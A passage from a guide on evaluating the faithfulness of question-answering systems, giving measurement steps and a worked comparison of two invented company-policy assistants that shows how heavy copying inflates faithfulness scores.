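1. *Decide how much copying the task calls for.* Write this down before scoring anything.
2. *Run both systems on the same questions and sources.* Give them the same instructions about length and wording. Include some questions that the sources don't answer.
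3. *Calculate the faithfulness score.* Use the same checker and threshold for both systems, and state whether the score counts sentences, claims or whole responses.
4. *Calculate the authored-only error rate.* Separate copied from authored sentences and report the share of authored sentences that fail. Report how many authored sentences there are as well.
5. *Report copying and length.* Give the share of copied sentences, the density and the average number of words.
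6. *Measure fact recall.* List the relevant facts for each answerable question, or for a random sample of them. Count a refusal as stating none.
7. *Report how often each system declines answerable questions and answers unanswerable ones.*
8. *Label a sample by hand.* For each system, draw copied and authored sentences at random, including ones that the checker passed, and hide from the annotators which system wrote them.

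Here is the result for two invented systems that answer employees' questions about company policies. The readers want short explanations, so the developer decided in step 1 that mostly new wording is better.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | **96%** | 91% |
| Copied sentences | 80% | 20% |
| Density | 18.0 | 2.5 |
| Words per answer | 95 | 70 |
| Authored sentences that the checker rejects | 16% | **11%** |
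| Authored sentences unsupported in hand-labelled sample | 13% (26 of 200) | **5%** (10 of 200) |
| Copied sentences unsupported in hand-labelled sample | 1% (2 of 200) | 1% (2 of 200) |
| Fact recall | 0.52 | **0.71** |
| Answerable questions declined | 9% | **3%** |
| Unanswerable questions answered | **22%** | 31% |

System A has the higher faithfulness score because it copies four fifths of its sentences. Of every 1,000 sentences from System A, the checker rejects 8 of the 800 copied ones (1%) and 32 of the 200 authored ones (16%), or 40 in total. For System B, it rejects 2 of 200 copied sentences (1%) and 88 of 800 authored ones (11%), or 90 in total. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that System B makes more than twice as many errors.

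The hand-labelled sample shows that much of this gap comes from false alarms. Weighting each sample by the share of sentences that it represents gives these estimates of the true error rate:

- System A: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 13% = 3.4%
- System B: 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 5% = 4.2%

A difference of 0.8 points is too small to be meaningful with samples of this size, so the two systems are about equally faithful in practice. But System B is clearly better on the sentences they write themselves, where it leads by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points.

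To compare the systems at equal copying, the developer can give the error rates for copied and uncopied sentences the same weights in both systems, as epidemiologists do with age groups when they compare death rates in populations of different ages. If each system copied half of its sentences and these error rates stayed the same, System A's overall error rate would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 13% = 7% and System B's would be 3%, which reverses the order given by the faithfulness score.

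This calculation assumes that both systems write sentences of similar difficulty. If System A copies whenever it can and writes its own sentences only when it must combine several policies, those sentences are harder than System B's, and the 13% rate may make System A look worse than it is. The developer can test this by asking both systems to answer in their own words and labelling a new sample. If System A's error rate drops to around 5%, its earlier errors came from the harder sentences. If it stays near 13%, System B is more accurate when writing in its own words.

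For employees who want explanations, System B is the better choice even before that test, because its answers are shorter and state more of the relevant facts. However, it answers 31% of the questions that the policies don't cover, which the developer should fix before release. For lawyers who need the exact wording of each policy, System A's copying would be an advantage if it marked its quotations. The main concern would then be its fact recall of 0.52, because it leaves out almost half of the relevant facts.
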